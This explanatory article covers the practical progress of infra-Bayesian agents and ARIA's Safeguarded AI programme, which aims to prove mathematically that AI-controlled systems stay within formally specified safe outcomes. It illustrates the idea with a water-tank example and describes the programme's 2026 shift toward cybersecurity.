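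Earlier work on infra-Bayesianism was mostly theoretical, with results on updating, on what such agents can learn and on limits to their regret. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) continues this line, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites Kosoy's work on similar problems. Aryal and colleagues write that comparatively little work had turned the theory into concrete agents. The theory's difficulty may be one reason. Its general form uses infinite sets of weighted distributions with constants attached, and Brittany Gelb was still writing introductions to the subject in 2025, five years after the original posts. In 2026, Aryal's team made the theory manageable by storing only the corner points of each set and considering only small problems without multi-step planning.

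### Safeguarded AI

Infra-Bayesian agents and the agents in causal influence diagrams have goals specified in advance, and the other two formalisms do not include goals, so none of the four defines when a trained network has a goal. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), largely avoids the question. Its approach is to describe the world and the acceptable outcomes in a formal language, then require a proof that a system's behaviour will lead only to those outcomes, whatever goals the system may have.

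A water tank shows the three parts. The model of the world is that, each hour, a controller changes the water level to half its current value plus 2 metres. The specification is that the level never goes above 10 metres. The proof is one line of arithmetic:

```
if level ≤ 10, then next level ≤ 10/2 + 2 = 7
```

The proof covers every starting level at or below 10 metres and any number of hours. An AI system could search for such a proof, and a small trusted program could check it. However, the proof is about the model, so it would not help if a second pipe, missing from the model, were also filling the tank.

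Real systems need a much richer language. ARIA asked its theory teams to define the syntax and meaning of one in a single "dissertation-length definition". In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann describes a common foundation for many existing notations, including differential equations, string diagrams and electronic circuits. It is to come from category theory and allow both ordinary probabilities and the unknown ones that infra-Bayesianism handles. A specification could, for example, limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, which became the basis for the database language SQL.

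When the programme began in 2024, ARIA wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely, and AI had advanced faster than expected. ARIA therefore cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved its £18 million to the language and related tools. David Dalrymple, who had launched the programme, became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

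The main applications are now in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. It also reports progress from an earlier project on pharmaceutical supply chains, in which the team interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes involved. ARIA dropped a planned second round of such projects outside cybersecurity.

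The language itself is less far along. In May 2026, about two years into the programme, Ammann still described the definition as something the programme aimed to deliver. It is due to end in late 2027. Success in cybersecurity would leave the hardest part of the language untested, because "this program never reads another program's memory" is much easier to state formally than "this plan harms nobody". Ammann expects that people will need to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions as AI systems take over more of the proving.
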